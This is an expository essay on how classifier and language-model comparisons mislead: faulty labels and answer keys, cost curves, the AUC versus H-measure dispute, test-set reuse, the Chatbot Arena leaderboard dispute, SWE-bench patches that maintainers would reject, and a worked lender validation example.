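| EffNetV2 | 87.1 | 88.2 | 36.7 |
| DINOv3 | 86.5 | 87.7 | 35.9 |
| SigLIP2-g | 86.7 | 89.0 | 42.6 |
| SigLIP2 | 85.8 | 88.4 | 43.0 |
| SigLIP | 84.9 | 87.9 | 43.7 |

Volkov and colleagues tested ten models. The new labels reverse the order of four of the 45 pairs, where the original leads were between 0.3 and 1.6 points. In each of the four, a model trained on ImageNet's labels falls behind a SigLIP model. EVA-02 keeps first place because its lead was much larger.

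The relabelling may slightly favour the SigLIP models, because the annotators saw suggestions from a similar model, and Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that suggestions can influence annotators. The reversals have little to do with simplicity, since all six models are large networks. The models differ in whether they learned from the labels that contained the errors.

### Faulty answer keys

In benchmarks for language models, the reference answers serve as the labels. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to review questions from six physics benchmarks. Of 308 apparent model errors, the reviewers attributed 194 to the question or its reference answer, 95 to the grading and only 19 to the model. On one condensed-matter physics benchmark, corrections raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 61% to 87%.

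Some leads also reversed. On the condensed-matter benchmark, where the physicists reviewed all 50 questions, the Chinese model Kimi K3 led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by eight points before the corrections and trailed it by one afterward. On another benchmark, PHYBench, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro went from leading GPT-5.6 Sol by 20 points to trailing it by 0.3. A model could lose points on PHYBench for how it wrote a correct answer. For example, the automatic grader had given no credit for P/(3√6) when the answer key had the equivalent √6P/18.

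The PHYBench reversal should be treated with some caution, because Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. Removing flawed questions from that group favours GPT-5.6 Sol over its rivals. However, most of the faults in the group were grading errors, and the new grading applied to every model.

Faulty answer keys can also leave a ranking almost unchanged. *From Small to Large* (2026) used one AI model to audit medical questions and another reviewer to defend the published answers. Removing the 125 questions that still looked faulty raised the accuracy of all twelve tested models by two to three points. Their order stayed the same, except that two tied models were no longer tied. But when the leading systems are within a point of one another, a few percent of wrong labels begin to determine their order, as *English Word Sense Disambiguation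 in 2026* (2026) notes.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong answer keys by comparing how 114 models responded to each question. Stronger models should match a correct key more often than weaker ones, so a key they match less often is probably wrong. A strong language model reviewed the 200 most suspicious items and judged that 95% had wrong keys.

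The audit also found that one model, Skywork-Reward V2, seemed to have learned the errors. It is a reward model, which picks the best of several answers, and it matched the suspected wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or that its developers may have tuned it too closely to them. Either way, its high score on one of these benchmarks comes partly from matching wrong labels.

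### Classes that people define

A label can be accurate and still become wrong for the user's purpose. For example, borrowers are usually classed as defaulting when they fall three months in arrears, but three months differs from four only in degree. Hand contrasts this with having or not having a tumour. His other examples of classes that depend on chosen thresholds include student grades and the diagnosis of deformed vertebrae in osteoporosis.

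Suppose 200 of 10,000 borrowers fall three months behind but recover before the fourth. Classifier A predicts default for 150 of them and B for 90. If default means being three months behind, A classifies 60 more of these borrowers correctly than B, but if it means four months, A classifies 60 fewer correctly. If A led by 50 cases overall (0.5 percentage points) under the three-month rule, it trails by 70 (0.7 points) under the four-month rule, even though the change affects only 2% of borrowers.

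Hand likens fitting the old definition closely to overfitting, so he thinks a looser fit may do better under the new definition. However, nothing in the example makes B the simpler classifier.

Friedman thought the difficulty often arises because analysts force a problem into the form their method requires. If the outcome is a number, such as months in arrears, they should predict the number. If they need classes and the threshold moves, they can retrain the classifier, provided they have kept the raw data, which is cheap to store, though Hand had noted that lenders often keep only the classes.

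Friedman's advice is sound, but predicting the average number of months in arrears is not enough. One borrower may be certain to fall one month behind, while another has a 10% chance of falling ten months behind and otherwise pays on time. Both average one month, but only the second can default under either rule. The lender needs to predict the probability of each possible number of months, and can then apply any threshold.

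Some definitions combine many conditions. Hand quotes one for credit cards in which a good account must be at least ten months old, with use in six of the latest ten months, purchases of more than $50 in at least three of the past 24 months, and no more than one instance of being 30 days late in those 24 months. A bad account meets a separate list of conditions, such as 90 days' delinquency on a balance of at least $50. A customer who has twice been 30 days late may be neither good nor bad. If the lender leaves such customers out of its training and test data, it will first apply its classifier to them in deployment.

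### Fitting one measure and using another

Analysts often fit a classifier using one criterion, evaluate it using a second and judge its usefulness in practice by a third. Hand's example is a model fitted by likelihood (how probable the model makes the observed outcomes), evaluated by error rate and used where the two kinds of error have different costs. He cites work by Thomas Benton on several real data sets, in which different criteria led to linear boundaries with very different directions.

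If a missed defaulter costs a lender ten times as much as a refused good customer, the best decision depends only on whether an applicant's risk of default exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. Confusing a 30% risk with a 60% risk worsens a model's likelihood but doesn't change the lender's decisions, while confusing 6% with 12% leads to costly mistakes but may hardly affect the likelihood. Refining a model by likelihood may therefore mostly improve risk estimates that don't affect the lender's decisions.

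When people know how they will use a classifier, Hand advises fitting it by the measure that matters for that use. They often know too little about the costs, and in that case he suggests a criterion that in effect averages over a range of them.

Friedman and Stine both complained that Hand criticized error rate and then based his main table on it. Hand explained that he wanted results from experts in each method and knew the relevant costs only for his own examples. These reasons explain his choice, but the table is still open to his own criticism, because nobody knows whether its small differences in error rate would also be small differences in cost.

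### Cost curves

Holte offered what he called an important exception to Hand's argument. He agreed that costs and class proportions are often unknown when people compare classifiers, but denied that this makes a comparison worthless. He and Chris Drummond had developed cost curves, which show a classifier's performance under every combination of costs and class proportions.

Let π be the share of defaulters, m the cost of missing one and f the cost of a false alarm, which here means refusing a good customer. Drummond and Holte's formulas, as *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) sets them out, combine the three unknowns into one:

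PC(+) = πm / [πm + (1 − π)f].

If a classifier got every case wrong, PC(+) would be the share of the total cost that came from missed defaulters. Dividing a classifier's expected cost by that worst possible total gives its normalized expected cost:

normalized expected cost = miss rate × PC(+) + false-alarm rate × [1 − PC(+)].

The result is 0 for a perfect classifier and 1 for one that is always wrong. A classifier's plot against PC(+) is a straight line from its false-alarm rate to its miss rate.

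Suppose classifier A misses 30% of defaulters and refuses 5% of good customers, while B misclassifies 15% of each group. A's normalized cost is 0.05 + 0.25 × PC(+), and B's is 0.15 at every value of PC(+). A's cost is therefore lower when PC(+) is below 0.4, and B's is lower when PC(+) is above 0.4.

At the crossing,

πm / [(1 − π)f] = 0.4/0.6 = 2/3.

If 40% of applicants would default, the two classifiers cost the same when a missed defaulter is as expensive as a refused good customer. At 20%, they cost the same when a missed defaulter is about 2.7 times as expensive, and at 10%, when it is six times as expensive. At 10%, A's error rate is 7.5% and B's is 15%, but B is still cheaper for any lender whose cost ratio is above six.

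A lender may be able to choose between A and B without knowing the exact figures. If it expects between 5% and 10% of applicants to default and believes that missing a defaulter costs at least 13 times as much as refusing a good customer, PC(+) is above 0.4 and B is cheaper. The plot also shows that neither classifier is worth using when PC(+) is below about 0.07. Accepting everyone has a normalized cost equal to PC(+), which is lower than A's cost in that range.

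Hand's bank-loan experiment corresponds to a single point on such a plot, because he set the cost ratio so that πm = (1 − π)f, which makes PC(+) 0.5. For the Japanese credit records, Holte's lines for C4.5's full tree and the one-level tree cross at about 0.45. The full tree has the lower expected cost below that value, and the one-level tree does above it.

Shifts within a class remain a problem, because they change the miss and false-alarm rates that cost curves hold fixed. If a recession makes defaulters look more like good customers and A's miss rate rises from 30% to 40%, the point where the lines for A and B cross moves from PC(+) = 0.4 to about 0.29. A lender at PC(+) = 0.35 would have chosen A from the old plot, but B would now have the lower expected cost. Wrong labels and changed class definitions alter the same two rates, so a large part of Hand's argument still holds.

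### The dispute over the area under the ROC curve

Each line on a cost plot represents one threshold. A classifier that produces risk scores has many possible thresholds, each with its own miss and false-alarm rates. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of defaulters caught against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes all the thresholds in one number.

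In his 2006 paper, Hand listed the AUC among the reasonable choices for people who don't know their misclassification costs. In a 2009 article in *Machine Learning*, he objected that the AUC averages over possible costs with weights that depend on the classifier.

The objection is easiest to see for a classifier whose predicted risks are correct. Let c = f/(m + f), the false alarm's share of the two costs. The cheapest policy is to decline applicants whose risk exceeds c. Scale the costs so that m + f = 1, and average the expected cost over values of c, weighting each by the share of applicants whose predicted risk equals it. The result is

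average cost = 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC).

If one classifier's predictions all lie between 5% and 15%, its AUC reflects only cost ratios between about 6 and 19. If a second classifier's predictions run from 1% to 60%, its AUC reflects a much wider range of ratios. But the lender's costs are the same whichever classifier it uses, so Hand considered it incoherent to compare them by AUC.

Hand's alternative, the H-measure, weights the possible values of c the same way for every classifier. His original default weights are proportional to c(1 − c), which emphasizes cases where the two kinds of mistake have nearly equal costs. The measure is 1 minus the ratio of the classifier's average cost to the average cost of assigning every case to whichever single class costs less at each c. A useless classifier scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. In 2014 Hand and Christoforos Anagnostopoulos proposed new default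 weights that peak at c = π, because missing a member of a rare class is usually the worse mistake. The bank-loan experiment uses the same convention.

The AUC and the H-measure can rank the classifiers in the cost-curve example differently. With one threshold each, A has an AUC of 0.825 and B has 0.85, whatever the share of defaulters. If 10% of applicants would default, the H-measure with the original weights is about 0.35 for A and 0.19 for B. The H-measure reverses the order because most of its weight falls on cost ratios below six, where A has the lower misclassification cost.

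The main reply came from José Hernández-Orallo, Peter Flach and Cèsar Ferri. In *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) and related papers, they pointed out that Hand's interpretation assumes that users always choose the cheapest threshold for their costs. Many users choose thresholds in other ways. A lender may decide to decline the riskiest 30% of applicants, for example. If every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely, the average error rate is

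1/2 + π(1 − π)(1 − 2 × AUC).

For a given population, this depends only on the AUC, so the AUC compares all classifiers on the same terms. People also commonly interpret the AUC as a measure of how well scores rank cases, which does not involve costs.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos acknowledged in 2013 that the AUC is coherent if the decision about one applicant can depend on other applicants' scores, as it does when a lender declines a fixed share of them. But they thought it was rarely, if ever, appropriate to treat all shares as equally likely. The lender Monedo, for instance, had historically accepted 20–40% of applicants, so a classifier's performance at a 90% acceptance rate hardly mattered to it.

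The choice of measure affects the ranking only when two ROC curves cross. If one classifier catches more defaulters than another at every false-alarm rate, it scores higher on both measures. When the curves cross, no default set of weights can replace knowledge of the costs. For example, a lender with 10% defaulters and a cost ratio of ten should choose B, although A has a much higher H-measure.

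## How published comparisons and leaderboards mislead

Hand's fourth premise is that a comparison can favour one classifier because of who ran it, even when the data are representative and the labels and misclassification costs are correct. Many comparisons appear in papers that introduce a new method, and the method's inventor usually runs them. The inventor knows how to get the best results from the new method and may know much less about the older ones, so Hand expects a substantial bias towards new methods. Disinterested researchers also have favourites. An expert in neural networks may get better results from them than from support vector machines, while an expert in support vector machines may find the reverse.

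### The ping-pong theorem

Hand quotes the "ping-pong theorem", a joke Hoadley made in a discussion with Leo Breiman, the inventor of random forests. If Hoadley's team gave Breiman its data and told him how well its best model had done, Breiman could build a random forest that did better. If Breiman then revealed his result, the team could build a segmented scorecard (a set of points-based models, one for each group of customers) that beat the forest.

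Part of each gain would be real, because the team that goes second knows what score to beat and can keep working until it does, but part would be luck. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good versions of its model, and chance moves each version's test score independently with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. On average, the highest-scoring version will score almost 0.6 points too high, so a published lead of that size may reflect only which team went last.

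Friedman shares Hand's distrust of published comparisons. He tends to ignore the top-ranked method and look at how the others rank, since the researchers probably have less skill with those and less reason to favour them. If a paper's new method beats boosted trees, and boosted trees beat a single tree, he would discount the first result and give some weight to the second. But he then learns nothing about the new method until somebody else includes it in a comparison. He trusts results more when they accumulate over years, and points out that logistic regression and decision trees have lasted because people kept finding them useful.

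A skilled analyst can narrow the gap between methods, so Gayler proposed comparing the effort each one takes to reach a given fit. Suppose boosted trees reach 91% accuracy after an afternoon's work, and a regression reaches it after an analyst has spent three weeks adding combinations of measurements by hand. The two would tie on final accuracy, but a company with few analysts would prefer the trees. Gayler's measure can favour an elaborate method, although he proposed it while defending simple ones.

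### A contest among 179 classifiers

One way to avoid the inventor's bias is to compare existing methods without proposing a new one. Fernández-Delgado, Cernadas and colleagues (2014) did this in *Do we Need Hundreds of Classifiers to Solve Real World Classification Problems?* They tested 179 classifiers from 17 families on 121 data sets, nearly all from the UCI repository, a public collection long used for such comparisons. For each data set, they treated the highest accuracy that any of the classifiers achieved as the maximum possible. A random forest ranked first, with 94.1% of the maximum, and a support vector machine ranked second, with 92.3%. The difference was not statistically significant, but they still called random forests "clearly the best family of classifiers".

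Wainberg, Alipanahi and Frey (2016), in *Are Random Forests Truly the Best Classifiers?*, found several faults in the study by Fernández-Delgado and colleagues. On 102 of the data sets, Fernández-Delgado's team chose each method's settings by its accuracy on half of the cases, then used the same cases in the final test. This probably inflated the scores of methods with settings to choose. The team also left a data set out of a classifier's average if the classifier failed to run on it, so the averages covered slightly different data sets.

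Wainberg and colleagues recalculated the average accuracies of the top eight classifiers, using only data sets that all eight had completed. A neural network now came first with 81.84%, followed by a random forest with 81.78%. The best support vector machine had 81.30%, and all eight fell within about one percentage point. The neural network was not a clear winner either, because it had failed on seven data sets, more than any of the others.

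The contest also illustrates Hand's point that one method's name can cover many procedures. Three of the five best classifiers were random forests, but Wainberg and colleagues point out that all three were the same program with different settings and wrappers. Hand also notes that linear discriminant analysis may give very different results after an analyst transforms the measurements to remove skewness. In preparing their data, Fernández-Delgado and colleagues replaced categories with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and acknowledged that this could greatly affect methods based on distances between cases. A poor result for such a method might therefore be due to the numbering.

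Hand also objects that a collection of data sets does not represent any population of problems, and that users care about their own problem rather than an average. The leading random forest beat the leading support vector machine on 56 data sets and lost on 55, and its average lead over the 119 that both completed was less than 0.01 points. But on a typical data set the two differed by 3.7 points, in one direction or the other. Some of that is noise, since the smallest data set has only ten cases. Even so, the averages are almost no help to someone choosing between the two for a single problem.

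Popular collections of data sets also become less reliable with use, because the more methods researchers try on them, the more will do well by chance.

None of these criticisms supports the case for simple classifiers. The eight top-ranked classifiers were all random forests, support vector machines or neural networks, and Wainberg and colleagues disputed only their order.

### Giving older methods a fair chance

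Other researchers have rerun published comparisons after tuning the older methods properly. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) examined recommender systems, which predict the items a user will want. They found 18 neural methods published at four leading conferences from 2015 to 2018 and could reproduce the results of only seven. They compared these seven with simple methods, such as recommending items similar to those a user already likes, and tried 35 settings for each simple method. The simple methods often beat six of the seven. The seventh clearly beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear method.

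One of the six, a neural method called Collaborative Memory Networks, had outperformed every competitor in the paper that introduced it, but that paper did not explain how the competitors were tuned. The test was how often an item held back from a user's history appeared among the top five recommendations. On one data set, the neural method succeeded for 80.7% of users and a simple graph-based method for 82.3%. On another, the neural method succeeded for 42.0%, more than the simple personalized methods. But recommending the most popular items to everyone, which was not among the comparisons in the original paper, succeeded for 54.3%.

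A larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural methods.

In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) found similar problems in research on metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together. Papers had often claimed to more than double the performance of decade-old methods, but much of the apparent progress came from changes unrelated to the proposed methods. For example, one widely cited paper from 2017 used a ResNet-50 network, while its competitors had used the older GoogLeNet. On a standard set of bird photographs, before any metric learning, the nearest image belongs to the right class 48.7% of the time with ResNet-50 and 41.1% with GoogLeNet, so the new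 method started more than seven points ahead.

In another case, the inventors' paper did not mention that their code froze part of the network during training, which added two points on the bird photographs. Most papers also checked accuracy on the test set during training and reported the best value. When Musgrave and colleagues gave every method the same network and chose the settings without using the test set, most methods performed about equally well.

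The audit most relevant to Hand's argument concerns domain generalization, which means building classifiers that work under conditions absent from the training data. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared eight specialized methods with ordinary training on seven collections of images. Each collection contains several kinds of image, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, and they held back one kind at a time for testing. They tried 20 random settings for every method and repeated the whole study three times, which required training 45,900 networks.

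Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy on the unseen kinds of image, and the special methods averaged between 65.5% and 67.2%. How the researchers chose the settings mattered more than the method. Ordinary training rose to 68.9% when they chose its settings by accuracy on the unseen kind of image, which is impossible in practice. Researchers who chose their own method's settings this way, but their competitors' settings properly, could report a lead of nearly two points even if their method were no better.

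These audits support Hand's claim that published gains are often inflated, but only the work on recommender systems favours simple methods. The other two compared different ways of training the same large networks. Another round of Hoadley's game might also reverse some of the results, since Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concede that some of the special methods might beat ordinary training if their supporters tuned them with equal care. Allowing every method 20 trials partly answers Gayler, because it equalises the number of computer runs, but it doesn't equalise the thought that went into choosing which settings to try.

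### Using a test set too often

Even if researchers treat every method fairly, they can gradually overfit a test set by using it again and again. A single test of a finished classifier is safe. With 10,000 test cases, its measured accuracy will be within 1.4 percentage points of its true accuracy at least 95% of the time. If researchers test k classifiers that they chose in advance, the margin that covers all of them at once is

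margin = √[ln(2k/0.05) / (2 × 10,000)].

For 1,000 classifiers, this is only 2.3 points. But the formula no longer applies once researchers use earlier scores to design later classifiers.

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt showed in 2015 how repeated submissions to the same test set can produce a misleadingly high score. Suppose a test set has 10,000 cases in two equally common classes. Someone who knows nothing about the cases submits 800 sets of random guesses. About half score slightly above 50% by luck. The cheat keeps those sets and submits the most common answer among them for each case. Because each set is right slightly more often than wrong on these particular cases, the combined answers score about 56%. On new cases, the same procedure would be right half the time. To protect against the worst cheating of this kind, the size of the test set must grow in proportion to √k, where k is the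 number of classifiers tested. This is much faster than the logarithm of k, which suffices when the classifiers are chosen in advance.

In practice, the damage has been milder. The order of image classifiers largely survived on the rebuilt ImageNet test set, and a study of more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle found little severe overfitting. Blum and Hardt suggested a possible reason based on their "Ladder" system, which reveals a score only when it beats the previous record by a clear margin. Most submissions therefore reveal nothing that a cheat could use, and the test set needs to be only about as large as if nobody had used the feedback. Researchers who respond only to convincing new records unintentionally follow the same rule. Another possible reason is that classifiers tend to make similar mistakes, so testing 1,000 of them gives far fewer than 1,000 independent chances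 of a lucky score.

*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) points out that the first explanation is weaker when a leaderboard reports several scores. Suppose three models are submitted in turn, and their error rates on two tasks are 10% and 90%, 40% and 40%, and 90% and 10%. The third model sets no record if the leaderboard shows only the average, so developers learn nothing about the test set from it. But if users can weight the tasks as they like, the third model becomes the best one for anyone who cares mainly about the second task. More submissions then count as records, which gives developers more feedback about the test set.

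Allouah and Duchi proved that the test-set size needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of criteria until it reaches the √k level. It reaches that level when the number of criteria is proportional to only the logarithm of k.

They also attacked four real collections of tests for language models. Each submission was a rule that randomly sent each question to one of two existing models. After up to 32,768 submissions, the attacker combined the successful rules by majority vote, much as in Blum and Hardt's attack. The final combination never came first on held-back questions. It came first on the reused questions in 48.5% of trials on average when the attacker could see only new records in the overall score, and in 95.2% when the attacker could see the separate task scores of every submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on every task.

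These were deliberate attacks, and nobody has shown that ordinary development does similar damage. But the reassuring evidence comes mainly from benchmarks that report a single score, while many language model leaderboards report five or ten.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a website created in 2023, avoids fixed test questions altogether. A visitor enters a request, sees answers from two unnamed language models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their scores, s_A and s_B:

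P(A beats B) = 1 / [1 + 10^((s_B − s_A)/400)].

A model 100 points ahead of another should win 64% of the votes between them, and one ten points ahead should win 51.4%.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied records of two million such contests and found that some companies had tested many versions of a model privately and could choose to publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before releasing Llama 4. Because every score includes some luck, the highest of several scores tends to be too high, as in the ping-pong example.

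To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model that had done about equally well in their own tests. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the uncertainty ranges of the two copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but it also supports the criticism, because the noise was enough to move a model several places up the ranking. A 17-point gap means winning only 52.4% of votes instead of 50%. Rankings can suggest differences that the data do not establish, as in the Fragile Families Challenge, where resampling the evaluation data often changed the winner.

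The two sides disagree more sharply about how much a company gains from private testing. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain, but their paper puts it at about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objected that the result depended on how widely the simulated versions varied in quality, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation supports the lower figure. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a score has a standard error of about six points, so the best of 50 equally good versions would score about 14 points too high. New votes after release then remove the error.

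An unsigned technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, explains much of the disagreement. A company that tests 27 versions of a model may publish one that scored well by luck, or one that voters actually prefer. The note treats only the first case as bias, because benchmarks are partly meant to help developers find their best model.

The distinction is sound for people who use models the way Arena's visitors do. For others, the second kind of selection is also a problem, and new votes do not remove it. A company that chooses among 27 versions by Arena votes gets the version that best suits Arena's visitors, which may not be the best for reviewing contracts or writing software. Hand described this mismatch, in which people choose a model by one criterion but need it to do well by another.

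Singh and colleagues tried to show how far a developer could adapt a model to Arena. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has 500 fixed requests and that a language model judges the answers, so the experiment does not show how much human voters' scores would rise. Neither side is neutral, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the paper's writers work for Cohere, which competes on it. LMArena has since promised to mark a score as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes if the developer tested more than ten versions in parallel.

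### From passing tests to usable code

The best direct evidence on whether benchmark scores carry over to people's work comes from programming. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model writes a patch (a change to the code), and automatic tests check whether it solves the problem. Like the faulty answer keys discussed earlier, these tests can reject correct patches that take a different approach. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often wrote the tests to check one particular solution.

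A patch can also pass the tests even though the project's maintainers would reject it. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three such projects to review 296 patches by five models, 265 of which had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so that a model whose patches did as well as the human ones would score 100%.

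Even after this adjustment, the models' approval rates averaged 24 points below their automatic test scores. About half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to use. Some did not fix the problem, some broke other parts of the program, and others were badly written or ignored the project's conventions.

The table shows how many of the study's 95 problems each model solved, according to the automatic tests. The models date from mid-2024 to late 2025.

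| Model | Problems solved | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 63 |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 66 |

The last three models are within about three points of one another. If two of them disagreed on 20 of the 95 problems, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be √20/95, or 4.7 points, so their order could easily be due to chance. The 35-point difference between the first model and the last is too large to be due to chance.

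The maintainers' judgments also changed the comparison most where the leads were small. GPT-5 solved one more problem than Opus 4, but METR found the quality of its code substantially worse than that of the Claude models' code. METR gives the average gap between test scores and approval rates with and without GPT-5. These two averages imply a gap of about 39 points for GPT-5 and 21 for the Claude models. GPT-5's adjusted approval rate was therefore about 26%, compared with an average of about 33% for the four Claude models, one of which scored much lower on the tests.

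Opus 4's nine-point lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet also brought little practical gain. It solved nine more problems, but the maintainers approved hardly any more of its patches. Many of the additional patches that passed the tests were too poorly written to accept. The 22-point improvement from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by contrast, came with a large increase in approved patches.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of better work. Each had one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually revises a patch after comments from the maintainers, and better instructions might have fixed many of the style faults. The study covers only three projects, and METR notes that models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5 might give different results. METR also found that approval rates rose about ten points a year more slowly than test scores, but it considers this weak evidence because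 the result depends on which models and projects it includes.

An earlier METR study found a larger mismatch between benchmark scores and usefulness. In early 2025, experienced open-source programmers took longer to finish work when they used AI, although the best models of the time could solve 40–52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own. The benchmark measured whether a model could produce a patch that passed the tests, but the programmers also had to check the code, correct it and make it fit the rest of the project.

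## Comparing classifiers for use in practice

An organization that needs a classifier has to run its own comparison, because published rankings are rarely based on cases, costs and ways of working like its own. Suppose a lender is choosing between a complex classifier, A, and a linear rule, B. In a first test on 10,000 cases, only A was right on 340 and only B was right on 260.

### Stating the problem first

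Before fitting any model, the lender should write down which applicants it will classify, over what period, how it will use the predictions and what each kind of mistake costs. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US bank regulators, also recommends starting with a clear statement of purpose, so that the data, methods and tests suit the intended use. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and is not enforceable.

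Hand remarks that commercial clients often cannot formulate a precise question because the world is too uncertain. A lender in this position can write down ranges instead, such as a default rate of 5–10%. It should also decide in advance how large a lead in accuracy would justify the extra cost. In the earlier example, each error costs £500 and the elaborate classifier, A, costs an extra £30,000, so A must prevent at least 60 errors per 10,000 applicants, a lead of 0.6 percentage points.

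The comparison is suspect if somebody wants to change the population, the period or the performance measure after seeing the results, or if nobody can say which applicants are missing from the records.

### A fair baseline and a realistic delay

B should get the same measurements, data preparation and number of tuning attempts as A. Otherwise A's lead may reflect extra effort by the team rather than a better method. The lender should also test the default rule and its existing classifier, which it would be replacing. Recording the hours spent on each classifier gives the team Gayler's measure of effort with little extra work. The team has probably neglected B if B does worse than the lender's existing linear scorecard, or if B's best setting lies at the edge of the range tried.

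The test cases should come later than the training cases, with a gap as long as the wait for outcomes. With 24-month loans, a classifier that went into use in January 2023 could have learned only from loans granted by December 2020. The lender should train on those loans, leave out the loans from 2021 and 2022, and test on loans granted from January 2023 onwards. It should choose each classifier's settings on an earlier pair of periods with the same gap, then refit both classifiers on all the loans granted by December 2020. Cai and Ye found that the newest available cases are especially valuable for training.

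The lender can also repeat the test with a random split of the same size. If A's lead is much larger on the random split, the population may have drifted, or one of the measurements may include information recorded after the decision, such as a field that staff update when a borrower falls behind.

### Several sites and periods

One later test is better than none, but it covers only one set of conditions. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* calls a single outside validation "only a snapshot" and recommends both building and testing models in several settings.

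Performance can differ between places even when the measurements predict the outcome equally well everywhere, because the mix of cases differs. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* gives the example of the Wells score for deep vein thrombosis, a type of blood clot. Researchers developed the score with hospital outpatients, and it does not rule out the condition reliably enough in general practice.

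A lender with several branches or regions can train both classifiers on all but one, test them on the one left out, and repeat for each. But tests at different sites in the same quarter are not fully independent, because a recession affects every branch at once. Five branches over six quarters therefore provide much less evidence about changing conditions than 30 separate quarters would. If A's overall lead disappears when the lender drops one branch or quarter, the lead may depend on something specific to that branch or quarter.

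### Two intervals for one lead

The lender should calculate A's lead from the cases on which the classifiers disagree. In the first test the lead is (340 − 260)/10,000, or 0.8 percentage points. With b and c for the two counts and n for the number of cases,

standard error = √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n.

If classifier A's error rate was 9.0% and B's was 9.8%, pairing their predictions case by case gives a standard error of 0.24 points for the difference, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 1.3 points. Treating the error rates as results from two separate samples would give a standard error of 0.41 points and a much wider interval that just reaches zero.

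This interval shows how much the lead might change if the lender drew another 10,000 cases from the same population. But the lender will use the classifier on a different population and so needs to know how much the lead varies from period to period.

Suppose that over the next six quarters A's lead is 0.9, 0.6, 0.1, −0.3, 0.2 and −0.2 points. The mean is 0.22 and the standard deviation, s, is 0.46. Treating each quarter as one observation gives

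interval = mean ± t × s/√6,

where t is 2.57 for a 95% interval from six observations. The result runs from about −0.27 to 0.70, so the data are compatible with A being slightly worse than B on average or clearly better.

If each quarter had 10,000 cases and the classifiers disagreed on 6% of them, pooling all 60,000 cases would give an interval from 0.02 to 0.41. Pooling treats the six quarters as one unchanging population, so the lender might conclude too readily that A was reliably better. Adding more cases from the same quarters would narrow the pooled interval but would not show how the lead changes over time.

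The interval from −0.27 to 0.70 is for the average lead over many quarters. A single quarter is less predictable. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* gives a formula for predicting a model's performance in one new setting:

mean ± t × √(τ² + SE²),

where τ² is the variance of the true lead between quarters, SE is the standard error of the mean, and t now has two fewer degrees of freedom than there are quarters. Sampling error accounts for about 0.06 of the observed variance of 0.21, which leaves 0.15 for τ². With t = 2.78, the true lead in a new quarter could be anywhere from about −1.0 to 1.4 points. The formula assumes that the true leads follow a normal distribution, which nobody can check with six quarters. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* warns that such intervals need caution even when they cover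 the right share of cases on average.

Both calculations also assume that future quarters will resemble the six already observed. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* expresses this as "exchangeability", which here means that the order of the quarters carries no information. That is doubtful in this example because A's lead averages 0.75 points in the first two quarters and −0.05 in the last four. A straight line through the six results falls by 0.2 points per quarter, slightly more than chance would readily explain. If the lead is fading, both intervals are too favourable to A.

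The lender could give more weight to recent quarters, but a shorter period contains fewer cases. In *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Han, Huang and Wang (2024) propose a method for choosing how many recent periods to use. For each possible window, it estimates the sampling error and the bias from including older periods whose results differ by more than sampling error can explain. It then chooses the window with the smallest sum of the two.

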